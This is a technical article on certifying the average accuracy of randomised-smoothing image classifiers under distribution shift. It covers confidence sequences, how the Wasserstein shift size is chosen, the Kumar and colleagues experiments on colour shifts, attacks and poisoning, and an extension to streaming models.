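Dividing α also makes it valid to plot the curves for all the noise levels together, but taking the highest curve at each ε doesn't give a certificate for a single model. Low noise is usually best for small shifts and high noise for large ones. The size of the shift isn't known at deployment, so the system has to use one noise level, and only that level's curve applies.

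### Adding pictures until the bound is high enough

If the first 10,000 pictures give a certified accuracy just below the required level, we can't label another 1,000 and compute an ordinary bound again. As explained earlier, an ordinary bound is valid only if we check the data once.

Suppose the true expected accuracy exactly equals the required level, so any bound above it is false. A tester computes an ordinary bound with α = 0.001 after every 1,000 pictures, up to 100,000. By a rough calculation, the chance that at least one of the 100 bounds is too high is a little over 1%. With α = 0.05, it is roughly 30%. Stopping because the labelling budget has run out is harmless, as long as the decision to stop doesn't depend on the scores.

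The tester can solve this problem by fixing the schedule of looks in advance. For five looks, the tester uses α/5 each time and can stop after any of them. Each look can include all the earlier pictures, because the error probabilities can be added up even if the looks aren't independent.

A confidence sequence goes further and allows the tester to continue indefinitely. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* gives two constructions. The first computes a new bound whenever the sample size reaches a power of two. At n = 2^k, it uses the error probability

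α / (k(k + 1))

These amounts sum to α over all k ≥ 1. Between two powers of two, the most recent bound remains valid. Looking only when the number of pictures doubles keeps the extra margin small, because the number of looks grows much more slowly than the number of pictures.

This schedule isn't well suited to a large sample, because it uses 90% of α on looks at 512 pictures or fewer. The paper allows other schedules, so a tester who doesn't intend to stop before 8,192 pictures can use α/2 there, α/6 at 16,384, α/12 at 32,768 and so on. At 131,072 pictures, this reduces the margin from 0.42 to 0.37 points.

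The second construction uses the betting idea from the previous section, with stakes that depend on the results so far. After H right answers in t tries, the gambler puts a share (H + ½)/(t + 1) of the money on "right" and the rest on "wrong", at odds that are fair if the candidate accuracy is the true one. In that case, the chance that the money reaches 1/α units at any point is at most α, so the tester can recompute the bound after every picture.

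The fixed stake from the previous section also allows this, but it works best near the sample size the tester chose it for. The next table compares the methods for an observed score of 87.5% and α = 0.001, with margins in percentage points. The figures are new calculations that use all of α for the lower bound.

| Method | When the tester may stop | Margin at 8,192 | Margin at 131,072 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
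| Ordinary bound | At one fixed n | 1.17 | 0.28 |
| Schedule with α/5 per look | At any of five doublings from 8,192 | 1.34 | 0.33 |
| Sequence with α/(k(k + 1)) | At any time | 1.67 | 0.42 |
| Betting on the running average | At any time | 1.83 | 0.47 |
| Betting with a fixed stake of 0.035 | At any time | 2.6 | 0.35 |

For a large planned sample, allowing testers to stop early lowers the confidence bound by 0.05 to 0.2 points, which is small compared with the ten-point penalty. A short schedule is simple and probably enough for most testers.

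Scores between 0 and 1 need a different sequence. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) recommends Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's empirical Bernstein sequence, with divided α as the alternative. A tester should take the formula from Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's original paper, because the 2025 paper adds a square root that would make the margin shrink only with about the fourth root of the sample size.

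### Savings from research on individual predictions

Most work on reducing the number of samples concerns certificates for individual predictions, which typically need 100,000 noisy copies of every input. Certifying 500 test pictures this way takes 50 million runs of the model, compared with 100,000 for the running example. *RRISE* (2026) lists three ways to reduce the computation while still sampling: stopping early, using fewer samples for easy inputs, and reusing results from related models.

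Adapting the number of samples to each input doesn't help with a certificate of average accuracy, because every picture already gets only one noisy copy. Using fewer samples overall does help, but the tradeoff differs from the one for certifying individual pictures. Seferis and colleagues tested Cohen and colleagues' networks on every 20th CIFAR-10 test picture with α = 0.001. At σ = 0.5, the average certified distance was 0.501 with 10,000 copies per picture, 0.430 with 1,000 and 0.276 with 100. Cutting the copies from 10,000 to 1,000 shortened the distance by about 14%. In the running example, going from 100,000 pictures to 10,000 lowers the certified accuracy by about 0.7 points, or 1% of its value, because the smoothing penalty makes up most of the deduction.

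A tester who wants to check a particular claim can also stop early. In experiments on CIFAR-10, *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* measured how many samples it took to decide whether a prediction was certifiably robust at a distance of 0.5. The betting sequence needed 531 on average and the doubling sequence 635. An earlier method by Horváth and colleagues, which tries 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 samples in turn with α/4 each, needed 1,976.

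For average accuracy, the number of pictures that early stopping saves depends on how close the claim is to the limit. Suppose the true expected accuracy is 0.875 and the tester wants to certify at least 0.70 at ε = 0.2. The betting sequence would typically confirm this after about 500 pictures. A claim of 0.77 would typically take about 95,000, more than the 82,000 that give an ordinary bound a 95% chance of success. Early stopping is also of little use to a tester who wants the highest certified accuracy, since every extra picture can improve the bound.

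Reusing certification results helps when a developer later compresses the model, for instance by storing its weights with fewer digits. In *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023) run the old and new models on the same noisy inputs and count how often their answers differ. If the old model gives an answer with probability at least L, and the two models disagree with probability at most ζ, the new model gives that answer with probability at least L − ζ. The error probability of this new bound is at most the sum of the error probabilities of the bounds L and ζ.

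Estimating a small disagreement rate takes relatively few samples, because p(1 − p) is small when p is near 0. For a target error of 0.5% and α = 0.01, Ugare and colleagues calculate that estimating a probability of 0.05 takes 41,500 samples, while estimating a probability of 0.5 takes 216,900. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, their method reduced the time to certify a compressed 110-layer network from 2.91 hours to 0.71 hours, with the same average certified distance. The gain was smaller on ImageNet. When they pruned 20% of a network's weights there, the method was sometimes slower than certifying the pruned network from scratch, because the original and pruned networks disagreed more often.

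The same subtraction works for average accuracy, since a new model can lose accuracy only on inputs where its answer has changed. The tester can count disagreements on unlabelled pictures from D. However, the subtraction counts every changed answer as a new mistake, although some changes correct old ones. If the old model has the running example's bound of 0.872 and the two models disagree on 1% of 10,000 pictures, the new model's bound is about 0.858. Scoring the new model directly on 10,000 labelled pictures would give about 0.865 if it were as accurate as the old one. Counting disagreements gives the higher bound only if the models disagree on fewer than about 0.4% of the pictures.

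## Setting the shift size and stating the certificate

The penalty formula needs a value for ε, which the procedure doesn't supply. Kumar and colleagues point out that the tester never has to compute the Wasserstein distance between D and D̃. The certificate applies only if the shift is no larger than ε. If next year's pictures shift by 0.5 on average, a certificate for ε = 0.2 is still true, but it doesn't guarantee anything about next year's accuracy.

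A tester can justify ε by working it out from a known cause of the shift, by estimating it from pictures of the same scenes before and after the change, or by starting from the lowest acceptable accuracy and solving for the largest tolerable ε.

### Working out the shift from its cause

Suppose a new processing step recolours every picture at random, and its three colour numbers are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviation s. Pairing each picture with its own recoloured copy is a coupling, so the average movement is an upper limit on the Wasserstein distance. The average length of a three-dimensional Gaussian vector is

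2√2 s/√π ≈ 1.60s

Kumar and colleagues used this formula to set the size of the colour shifts they tested ordinary models on. With s = 0.125, the average movement is just under 0.2, so it is within ε = 0.2. For brightness and saturation, they drew both parameters uniformly between 0 and b, which gives an average ℓ₁ movement of b.

The colour formula slightly overestimates the average distance. Adding the same amount to all three numbers leaves the picture unchanged, so only two dimensions matter, and the average distance is s√(π/2), or about 1.25s. An ε of 0.2 therefore covers any s up to 0.159.

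A specification can also set the shift size. If a camera maker guarantees that no colour channel drifts by more than a factor of 1.08 in either direction, each colour number has size at most log₂ 1.08 = 0.111, and the whole vector has length at most √3 × 0.111 = 0.192. This limit holds for every picture, so the tester can use the smaller per-picture penalty and certify an accuracy of about 0.812 instead of 0.772.

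Limiting how often large changes occur also limits the average movement. Kumar and colleagues restricted one of their simulated attackers this way. If a change was larger than a limit γ, the attacker made it only with probability γ divided by the size of the change. The expected movement therefore never exceeded γ, and the researchers didn't have to measure it.

### Estimating the shift from paired pictures

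Suppose a manufacturer is about to replace the software that turns raw sensor data into pictures. A tester can run 10,000 raw files through both the old and new versions. For each file, the tester divides the new intensity by the old one in each of the three colours, takes the base-2 logarithm of each ratio, subtracts the average of the three logarithms from each, and computes the length of the resulting vector. If the software changed only the colours, this length is the distance between the two pictures.

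The average distance over all possible files is again an upper limit on the Wasserstein distance, but the tester knows only the average over 10,000 of them. Kumar and colleagues had the same problem when they measured attacks on a test set, and they used Hoeffding's inequality to get an upper limit with 99% confidence:

upper limit = average movement + c × √(ln(1/δ) / (2m))

Here m is the number of pairs, δ is the allowed error probability, and c is a cap on each movement. With an average movement of 0.18, c = 1, m = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the upper limit is 0.18 + 0.015 = 0.195. Rounding it up to 0.2 lowers the certified accuracy by about a quarter of a percentage point.

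The certificate can now fail in two ways. The lower confidence bound is too high with probability at most 0.001, and the limit on the shift is too low with probability at most 0.01. The probability that at least one is wrong is at most 0.011, even if the two errors are related, so the overall confidence is 98.9%. In this example, the tester could raise it to 99.8% without increasing the shift size, because with δ = 0.001 the upper limit is 0.1986, which still rounds up to 0.2.

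The cap has to come from knowledge of the process, such as a limit in the software's code. The largest movement in the sample can't serve as the cap, because rarer pictures may move further. In one of Kumar and colleagues' tests, the attack was limited to alterations no larger than 2, which gave them a cap. The pairs must also be independent draws from D, and the estimate applies only to the change that produced them, so another software update requires new pairs.

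### Why unpaired pictures are not enough

Often there are no pairs, only some pictures from last year and some from this year, all of different scenes. On the colour scale, the shift size can't be estimated by matching the two sets to minimize the average distance. Pictures of different scenes are infinitely far apart on that scale, so the average would be infinite even if the cameras hadn't changed.

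Distances between pixel values are at least finite, but a sample estimates them poorly in high dimensions. According to Chewi and colleagues, for data in a cube with sides of length 1, the expected Wasserstein distance between n random draws and the distribution they came from shrinks like n^(−1/2) in one dimension, √(log n / n) in two, and n^(−1/d) in d ≥ 3. In general, no better rate is possible. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many pictures in one dimension and 2^d times as many in d ≥ 3 dimensions, or eight times as many in three.

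Fournier (2022) worked out explicit constants in *Convergence of the empirical measure in expected Wasserstein distance*. The next table applies them to data with a diameter of 1, meaning that no two points are more than 1 apart.

| Dimensions | Limit on expected error, 10,000 draws | Limit on expected error, 1,000,000 draws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.024 | 0.0024 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.037 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
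| 9 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| 100 | above 1 | above 1 |

In 100 dimensions, the limit falls below 0.1 only after about 10^130 draws, and even a small colour picture has 3,072 pixel values. To get a valid upper limit on the shift, the tester would have to add the errors of both samples to the distance between the samples. In nine dimensions, with 10,000 pictures in each sample, the errors would add about 1.3, more than the largest possible distance.

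Paired data avoid the problem because each pair gives a single number, and the average of 10,000 numbers between 0 and 1 is accurate however many pixels the pictures have. Without pairs, each picture needs a close neighbour in the other sample, and close neighbours are very rare in high dimensions.

The number of pixels can overstate the difficulty. *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (Weed and Bach, 2017) shows that how fast the error falls depends on the intrinsic dimension of the data, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which the pictures vary. It also shows that the error can fall much faster while the sample is small. But once the sample is large, halving the error with 20 intrinsic dimensions would still take about a million times as many pictures.

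A better estimator wouldn't help much. *On the Minimax Optimality of Estimating the Wasserstein Metric* (Liang, 2019) shows that estimating only the Wasserstein distance between two distributions, rather than the distributions themselves, improves the best possible rate by at most a logarithmic factor. For some other quantities, the gain is larger. Smooth distributions allow faster rates, but in 100 dimensions, with densities that have one degree of smoothness, the error shrinks only like n^(−1/51).

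However, unpaired pictures can show that ε is too small. For each picture, the tester takes the base-2 logarithms of its average red, green and blue intensities, subtracts the mean of the three, and treats the results as a point in three dimensions. (No channel may be completely dark.) Recolouring a picture by a distance of 0.2 moves its point by exactly 0.2. The distance between last year's average point and this year's is therefore at most the Wasserstein distance. If the averages are clearly 0.3 apart, even allowing for sampling error, ε = 0.2 is too small. The shift could still be large even if the averages agree, because half the pictures might have become redder and the other half bluer.

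### Working back from the required accuracy

A tester who can't put a number on the future shift can ask how large a shift the model can tolerate. The largest ε is the one that solves

ψ(ε) = lower confidence bound − required accuracy

For Gaussian noise, the solution is

ε = 2σ × Φ⁻¹((1 + lower confidence bound − required accuracy) / 2)

Suppose a customer needs an accuracy of 0.80. In the running example, the difference is 0.8717 − 0.80 = 0.0717, and the formula gives a shift size of 1.6 × Φ⁻¹(0.53585) = 0.144. The next table gives the results for other requirements. Its last column uses the formula from Cohen and colleagues, which applies when the tester can limit how far every picture moves.

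| Required accuracy | Largest average movement | Largest movement of any picture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.85 | 0.044 | 0.078 |
| 0.80 | 0.144 | 0.234 |
| 0.75 | 0.245 | 0.368 |
| 0.70 | 0.347 | 0.488 |

The tester can choose ε after seeing the scores. If the required accuracy is above 0.8717, no ε is small enough, and the tester needs a better model or, if the gap is tiny, a larger sample.

The tolerance of 0.144 is equivalent to making red alone about 10% stronger relative to the other colours. An engineer may know from experience that the cameras drift less than that, or may check by photographing the same colour charts every month. The calculation itself is no evidence that the real shift will stay below 0.144.

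### Shifts that the certificate does not cover

Some changes are outside the certificate however large ε is, because they make the distance infinite.

A change of labels is one example. If an archive's owner decides that pickups now count as cars instead of trucks, the pictures stay the same, but some of the model's right answers become wrong. A change in class proportions is another example, as explained earlier.

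The distance is also infinite if the new distribution contains pictures that are not transformed versions of old ones. An "old" picture is any picture that could have come from D, sampled or not. On the colour scale, this rules out blur, cropping, fresh snow on the road and a new model of truck. If D is the distribution of pictures from a camera on a particular road, next year's photographs of different trucks are covered, as long as the traffic and scenery are of the same kind and only the colours have changed.

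Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the distances they used may not suit more complicated shifts, such as perceptual changes. A later section discusses distances that suit other shifts.

### Allowing for a small share of uncovered cases

Real shifts rarely consist only of recolourings, and the Wasserstein distance is infinite if recolouring fails to cover even one case in a million. A small change to the proof allows for such cases.

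Suppose we can pair D with D̃ so that at most a share η of the pairs have different labels or an infinite distance, and the remaining pairs are at most ε apart on average. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so an uncovered pair can lose at most 1. By the same argument as before, the remaining pairs lose at most ψ(ε) on average. The total loss is then at most

(1 − η) × ψ(ε) + η ≤ ψ(ε) + η

So the tester simply subtracts η as well:

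certified accuracy = lower confidence bound − ψ(ε) − η

With η = 0.02, the running example's certified accuracy falls from 0.772 to 0.752.

For a change in class proportions, η is the total variation between the old and new proportions. This follows because the total variation is the smallest probability of a mismatch that any coupling can achieve, a fact that Chewi and colleagues set as an exercise. If cats go from 10% to 13% of the pictures and dogs from 90% to 87%, η is 0.03, provided the pictures within each class move by at most ε on average.

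This correction assumes that the model was right on every uncovered case before the change and wrong on every one after it, so it is often far too large. For the model that is right on 95% of dogs and 80% of cats, an increase in cats from 10% to 30% lowers accuracy from 93.5% to 90.5%, a loss of 3 points, but η is 20 points. A tester who knows the new proportions should measure the accuracy of each class and weight the results by those proportions.

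For other changes, the tester may be able to inspect cases one by one. If the new software changes nothing but the colours in each of 1,000 randomly chosen raw files, η is at most 0.0046 with 99% confidence. The tester must add the remaining 0.01 to the total failure probability.

The same idea also helps when there is no natural cap for Hoeffding's inequality. The tester can choose a cap of 1 and count every pair that moves further as uncovered. The tester can also skip ε and compute ψ(distance) for each pair, or 1 if the pair is uncovered. By the proof, the loss is at most the average of these numbers, which lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the 10,000 pairs give an average of 0.089 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The empirical Bernstein bound then limits the loss to 0.092 with 99% confidence, and the certified accuracy is 0.780. This figure covers only the change that produced the pairs,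 whereas a certificate for ε = 0.2 covers every recolouring of that size.

### The complete certificate

For the running example, the full statement is:

> With 99.9% confidence, the randomised model has an expected accuracy of at least 0.772 on every distribution within a Wasserstein distance of 0.2 from the original distribution D. The distance between two pictures with the same label is the length of the shortest colour shift that turns one into the other.

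The calculation is 0.8717 − 0.0995 = 0.7722, rounded down. It depends on these assumptions:

- The tester drew 100,000 pictures independently from D, with correct labels. Nobody had used them to train or tune the model or to choose the noise.
- Each picture received one independent Gaussian tint with σ = 0.8 and one score of 0 or 1.
- The tester fixed n, α and the Clopper–Pearson method in advance, looked at the scores once, and certified one model.
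- The deployed system uses the same base model, adds a fresh tint with σ = 0.8 to every picture, and returns the single answer that results. Nobody who alters the pictures can see the tints in advance.
- The shift changes only the colours. Labels and class proportions stay the same, and every new picture is a recoloured version of one that could have come from D.
- The average movement is at most 0.2.
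- Rounding, both in picture files and in the computer's arithmetic, has a negligible effect on accuracy.

If the tester estimated ε from the paired pictures with δ = 0.01, the statement should begin "With 98.9% confidence" and name the software update it covers. If up to 1% of cases might not be covered, the certified accuracy is 0.762.

### Checking someone else's certificate

1. Recompute the figure from the number of right answers, n, α, σ and ε. No certificate can exceed 1 − ψ(ε), so with σ = 0.8 and ε = 0.4, even a perfect score can't certify more than 0.803.
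2. Count the independent pictures. If there are more scores than pictures, ask how the bound allows for it.
3. Ask how many models and noise levels the tester tried on the certification sample, and how often anyone looked at the scores before the end.
4. Look at some pictures that have moved by ε, because the meaning of the number depends on the distance used. In pixel distance, a movement of 0.2 spread evenly over 3,072 values changes each by less than one intensity step out of 255.
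5. Ask where ε came from. An estimate needs paired data, a justified cap and its own share of the failure probability.
6. Ask which expected changes are outside the chosen transformation, how common they are, and whether the tester subtracted η for them.
7. Check that the system in use adds the same noise as the one the tester certified, and that it doesn't take a vote or retry with a new tint.

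## What the published experiments certified

Kumar and colleagues tested the procedure on three kinds of change to small photographs: natural changes such as recolouring, alterations by an attacker, and alterations that make pictures useless for training. The 2022 version uses only CIFAR-10. The ICLR version adds colour, brightness and attack experiments on SVHN, a set of similarly small photographs of house numbers in which the model has to recognise a digit.

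### Natural shifts

The CIFAR-10 classifier was a ResNet-110, an image network with 110 layers, and the SVHN classifier was a 20-layer version. Training on one graphics card took a few hours for the larger network and about twenty minutes for the smaller one. Each certificate used 100,000 samples at 99.9% confidence and took about 25 seconds. The researchers trained networks at several noise levels and certified them at several levels of smoothing noise.

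Two results on CIFAR-10 do not depend on the size of the shift, because the smoothing noise has no penalty:

| Shift | Smoothing noise | Best training noise | Certified accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hue | Random rotation around the whole colour wheel | Rotations of up to 180° | 87.9% |
| Colour balance | One colour channel chosen at random | Gaussian tint with σ = 0.8 | 87.1% |

In both cases, certified accuracy tended to increase with the training noise. The true confidence is probably below 99.9%, because the samples must have reused some pictures.

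For the other kinds of noise, certified accuracy falls as the shift grows. Kumar and colleagues published these results only as curves. Each curve starts at the lower confidence bound and falls by ψ(ε), so we can calculate how far it falls but not where it starts. The next table gives the fall for the smoothing noise in their main comparison, which was Gaussian with σ = 10 for colour and uniform with a range of 12 for brightness and saturation.

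| Shift size ε | Fall in the colour curve (points) | Fall in the brightness and saturation curve (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 8.3 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 16.7 |
| 4 | 15.9 | 33.3 |

These are large shifts. Making red four times stronger relative to the other colours is a colour shift of about 1.6, which causes a drop of a little over 6 points. A saturation shift of 1 adds the picture's average saturation to every pixel before rescaling.

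The colour curve probably starts at about 87% or higher. With σ = 10, many tinted pictures show little more than one colour, and the network trained with a noise of 0.8 classified about 87% of pictures correctly when given only one channel. If the curve starts at 87%, the certified accuracy for ε = 2 is about 79%, which is an estimate and not a value from the published plot. With random-channel noise, the certified accuracy would be 87.1% for the same shift, so that noise is the better choice for all but small colour shifts.

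### Comparison with models that add no noise

A certificate can be correct but too low to be useful, such as a guarantee of at least 5% accuracy on a ten-class task. To show that their certificates did not have this problem, Kumar and colleagues compared them with the measured accuracy of two models that classify pictures without adding noise, one trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures and the other on randomly transformed ones.

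The researchers shifted the test pictures by random amounts and measured the accuracy of both models. They plotted each result at the ε equal to the average size of the random changes, next to the certified accuracy for that ε. The certified model used the smoothing noise already given for each shift, and its training noise was 0.8 for colour, 180° for hue and 8 for brightness and saturation.

The certified accuracy was often higher than the measured accuracy of the ordinarily trained model. Where it was, the randomised model must be more accurate than the ordinary one on the tested shift, apart from sampling error, because its accuracy can't be below its certificate. The comparison somewhat favours the ordinary model, because the average size of the changes is only an upper limit on the Wasserstein distance, so the true shift may have been smaller than plotted.

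Kumar and colleagues used random changes because natural ones are not chosen to cause errors. They note that a worst-case shift could lower the accuracy of both comparison models further, but the certificate already allows for such a shift.

The model trained on transformed pictures is a harder test. For small shifts, the certified accuracy was reasonably close to this model's measured accuracy, and for hue the two were almost equal. The close match for hue is partly a result of how the comparison was set up. If the shift rotates each picture's hue by a random angle from the whole colour wheel, running the trained network on shifted pictures is the same as running the randomised model on the originals.

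Training on transformed pictures may provide most of the practical protection. A team that cares only about typical colour shifts could train this way and leave out the smoothing noise at deployment. The noise adds a guarantee for shifts that nobody has tested.

### An attacker with an average budget

For deliberate attacks, Kumar and colleagues measured distance by pixel values and added Gaussian noise to every pixel. On CIFAR-10 they used the noise-trained networks that Cohen and colleagues had released. They trained their own for SVHN in a similar way.

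The attacker's limit applies to the average size of the alterations, so the attacker can alter some pictures more than others. In an invented example, 40% of pictures need an alteration of size 0.1 to cause a mistake, another 40% need 0.3, and the rest need 1. An attacker who may alter each picture by at most 0.1 can fool the model on 40% of them. If 0.1 is instead the limit on the average, altering those pictures uses only 0.04 of it. The remaining 0.06 is enough to alter another 20% of all pictures by 0.3, so the attacker can fool the model on 60%.

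To attack the undefended model, the researchers used a standard method to search for the smallest alteration to each picture that causes a mistake, and they kept the alteration only if it was below a threshold. Raising the threshold fools the model on more pictures but increases the average alteration size. The researchers repeated this for many thresholds and compared the model's accuracy under each attack with the certified accuracy at the same average alteration size.

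The certificate guaranteed much more accuracy than an unprotected network retained under attack. The comparison did not include networks trained to resist such attacks, which would have been a harder test.

The researchers also attacked the randomised model. An alteration only raises the chance that this model makes a mistake, so no single size is certain to work. For each picture, the attacker therefore tried 16 sizes, from 1/8 to 2, and chose the largest one for which the increase in the error rate, divided by the size, was above a threshold. For example, if an alteration of size 0.5 raises the error rate on one picture from 10% to 50%, the gain is 0.8 per unit of size. If it raises the error rate on another picture from 5% to 15%, the gain is 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the attacker alters the first picture by at least 0.5 and leaves the second unchanged unless another size gives a gain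 above the threshold.

This attack measures how much accuracy one attacker can remove, and the certificate puts an upper bound on what any attacker can remove, so the randomised model's worst-case accuracy lies between the two curves, apart from sampling error. The attack used 10% of each data set, and changing the function that guided it made very little difference.

Pixel distance gives much weaker protection against visible changes than the colour scale does. With pixel noise of σ = 0.5, the penalty is about 20 points even for a shift of 0.25, which is barely visible when spread evenly over a picture.

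### Training on poisoned data

Some people want to publish photographs without letting others train a model on them. In 2021, Hanxun Huang and colleagues proposed a method that alters pictures slightly to make them "unlearnable". It adjusts both a helper network and the pictures to reduce the helper's errors, whereas ordinary training adjusts only the network. A new network trained on the altered pictures does well on other altered pictures but badly on clean ones, probably because it has learned to rely on the alterations.

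A dishonest seller could use the same trick to deceive a buyer by supplying a useless classifier with a validation set on which it scores well.

Kumar and colleagues used the theorem in reverse to limit this deception. The tester has only poisoned pictures, so the original distribution D is the poisoned one and the shifted distribution D̃ is the clean one. (The paper uses the two symbols the other way round.) If no alteration is larger than ε, the distance between the distributions is at most ε, and

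certified clean accuracy = lower confidence bound on poisoned pictures − ψ(ε)

Training on poisoned pictures doesn't invalidate this, because the theorem allows any base model. But the tester must know how large the alterations can be. For example, with σ = 0.4 and alterations of at most 0.2, the penalty is 0.197, so a lower confidence bound of 0.80 on poisoned pictures would certify a clean accuracy of 0.603. Since the limit applies to every picture, the tester could use the smaller per-picture penalty and certify about 0.634.

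The experiment divided the 60,000 CIFAR-10 pictures as follows:

| Pictures | Use | Altered? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20,000 | Training the helper network, then discarded | During the helper's training |
| 20,000 | Training the classifier | Yes |
| 10,000 | Validation, and computing the certificate | Yes |
| 10,000 | Final test of clean accuracy | No |

The helper stayed fixed so that the alterations were independent of each other. To show that such an attack is realistic, Kumar and colleagues give the example of a camera that poisons each photograph as it takes it. The camera has access to only a few pictures, so it would probably use a fixed helper that the manufacturer had already trained.

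The experiments included two versions of the attack on the randomised model. In one, the poisoner ignored the smoothing noise. In the other, the poisoner added noise when training the helper and choosing the alterations, and used eight random draws to estimate the noise's average effect. Each result is the average of five independent runs.

The fixed-helper attack still worked on the undefended model, which had high accuracy on poisoned validation pictures and low accuracy on clean test pictures. The randomised model had similar accuracy on both, even with large alterations. Kumar and colleagues state in the 2022 version that overall accuracy fell substantially, but the ICLR text omits this.

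The fall in accuracy limits what the paper calls a "hardness result" against unlearnable data. Under the theorem, a poisoner with a small ε cannot make validation accuracy high while clean accuracy is low, but both can still be low. A buyer who tests the randomised model will therefore notice that it is poor, but a photographer who only wants to make the pictures less useful for training may still succeed.

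### How strong the evidence is

The theorem doesn't depend on these experiments, but they help show whether a model can remain accurate enough under the noise for the certificate to be useful. A model can do so for hue and colour shifts on CIFAR-10. The evidence for other tasks is limited.

The pictures in both data sets are only 32 by 32 pixels. A typical ImageNet network takes pictures of 224 by 224, with 49 times as many values, so changing every value by the same amount gives a pixel distance seven times as large. Distance on the colour scale doesn't grow with picture size because the scale always has three numbers. But a model that must tell many similar classes apart may depend more on colour than one that separates trucks from cats or one that reads digits, which are legible in almost any tint.

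Kumar and colleagues also simulated all the natural shifts, applying colour, hue and brightness changes by computer, so every shift fitted the transformation exactly and had a known average size. The experiments don't show how well a real change of camera or season fits these assumptions. The networks are also old, and newer ones may be more or less accurate on strongly tinted images.

The paper reports repeated runs only for the poisoning experiment, so it is unclear how much the 87.9% and 87.1% would vary if someone trained the networks again. ICLR accepted the paper by Kumar and colleagues as a poster in 2023, but reviewers don't normally rerun experiments. All the results in this section, including the extension below, come from one research group at the University of Maryland.

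### The extension to streams

Many models process a continuous stream instead of separate pictures. A speech recogniser, for instance, might use the last half-second of sound to identify a word. Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi (2023), in *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window*, extended the certificate to models that use only the latest w items, called the window, at each step.

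The certificate covers the average score over all t steps of the stream:

average performance = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_t) / t

Each f is a score between 0 and 1 for one step. The system adds random noise to every item, and an attacker may alter the items by at most ε on average. The theorem limits the loss in expected average performance to

w × ψ(ε)

The factor w appears because each item belongs to up to w windows. With w = 3, altering one sound fragment can affect three consecutive predictions. The proof changes the items in a window one at a time. Each change lowers the expected score by at most ψ of the distance that item moves, and adding up the losses over all windows counts each item at most w times. Jensen's inequality then gives the formula, as it did for separate pictures.

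The penalty doesn't grow with the length of the stream, because each decision depends only on a fixed window of items. Earlier certificates for systems that make a sequence of decisions get weaker as the sequence gets longer, because each decision may depend on everything before it. The same formula holds if the attacker can alter an item differently in every window, but ε then limits the average over all these alterations.

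Kumar and colleagues did not prove that this penalty is as small as possible, and for Gaussian noise it can be smaller. We can treat the whole window as one large input, which moves by no more than the sum of its items' movements. This sum averages at most wε, so the loss is at most ψ(wε). The next table compares the two penalties for ε = 0.2 and σ = 0.8.

| Window size w | w × ψ(ε) | ψ(wε) |
| --- | --- | --- |
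| 1 | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| 2 | 0.199 | 0.197 |
| 5 | 0.497 | 0.468 |
| 10 | 0.995 | 0.789 |

The difference is negligible for the windows of two items in the main experiments, but it matters for longer ones.

Those experiments used networks for two tasks. The first was detecting spoken digits in quarter-second clips of audio with background noise, such as a running tap. The second was recognising six activities, including walking and sitting, from five-second windows of motion-sensor readings.

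The certificates were stronger for smaller windows, as the formula predicts. The randomised models always scored above their certificates under attack. This is consistent with the theorem but is weak evidence for it, because a better attack might have lowered the scores further. The attack on separate items greedily altered the newest item whenever that caused a mistake and the budget allowed it, without saving any of the budget for more vulnerable items later. Attacks that could alter every window separately were much more effective.

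Unlike the certificate for pictures, the streaming certificate covers only one particular stream and altered versions of it, not new recordings. The proof also assumes that the alterations are fixed before the system draws its noise, so it doesn't cover an attacker who sees the noise in earlier items still in the window.

A tester who wants a stated confidence level also needs a lower confidence bound. Consecutive windows share noisy items, so their scores are not independent and the Clopper–Pearson bound doesn't apply to all the scores together. With windows of two items, the tester can separate the odd-numbered steps from the even-numbered ones. Windows within each group share no items, so the noise in their scores is independent. The tester can then compute a bound for each group, using α/2 for each, and average the two. For 10,000 steps, an observed score of 87.5% in each group and α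 = 0.001, the averaged bound is about 1.6 points below the observed score, compared with 1.05 points for 10,000 independent pictures.

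## When another certificate fits better

A certificate of average accuracy can't give some users the guarantee they need. A hospital might need to know that one patient's scan would get the same diagnosis after a tiny change. A company might not want to add noise to its inputs, or might expect the mix of classes to change instead of the colours. Other methods cover these cases, with different assumptions and drawbacks.

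### A guarantee for a single input

Cohen and colleagues certify one input at a time, using a vote over noisy copies instead of a single noisy run. For each picture, their procedure takes these steps:

1. Run the base model on 100 noisy copies and note the most frequent answer.
2. Run it on 100,000 new noisy copies and compute a lower confidence bound p on the probability of that answer.
3. If p is above 0.5, certify the answer for every alteration smaller than R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

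The radius R is the distance d at which the worst-case formula from the section on the penalty, Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), falls to one half. With σ = 0.5, a bound of p = 0.9 gives a radius of 0.64, and p = 0.99 gives 1.16.

The certified radius is the largest that is valid for every base model with the same p, but it can be far too small for a particular model. Cohen and colleagues construct a classifier whose vote stays the same however far the input moves, even though the formula certifies only an arbitrarily small distance.

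In this literature, "certified accuracy at radius r" means the share of test pictures that the vote classifies correctly and certifies to a radius of at least r. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it was 49% at a radius of 0.5, while the vote was right on 67% of the unaltered pictures. r limits how far each picture moves, whereas ε limits the average movement. The two kinds of certified accuracy also describe different models, so a user can't compare them directly.

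The CIFAR-10 results of Cohen and colleagues for σ = 0.5 are enough to compare the vote with the randomised model. A picture certified at radius R has a smoothed score of at least Φ(R/σ), so the share of pictures certified at each radius also gives a lower limit on the randomised model's accuracy. The next table gives new calculations of the accuracy each model is guaranteed to keep on the test pictures, apart from rounding and rare certification errors.

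| Shift in pixel distance | Vote | Randomised model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Every picture moves by at most 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Pictures move by 0.25 on average | 0.13 | 0.34 |

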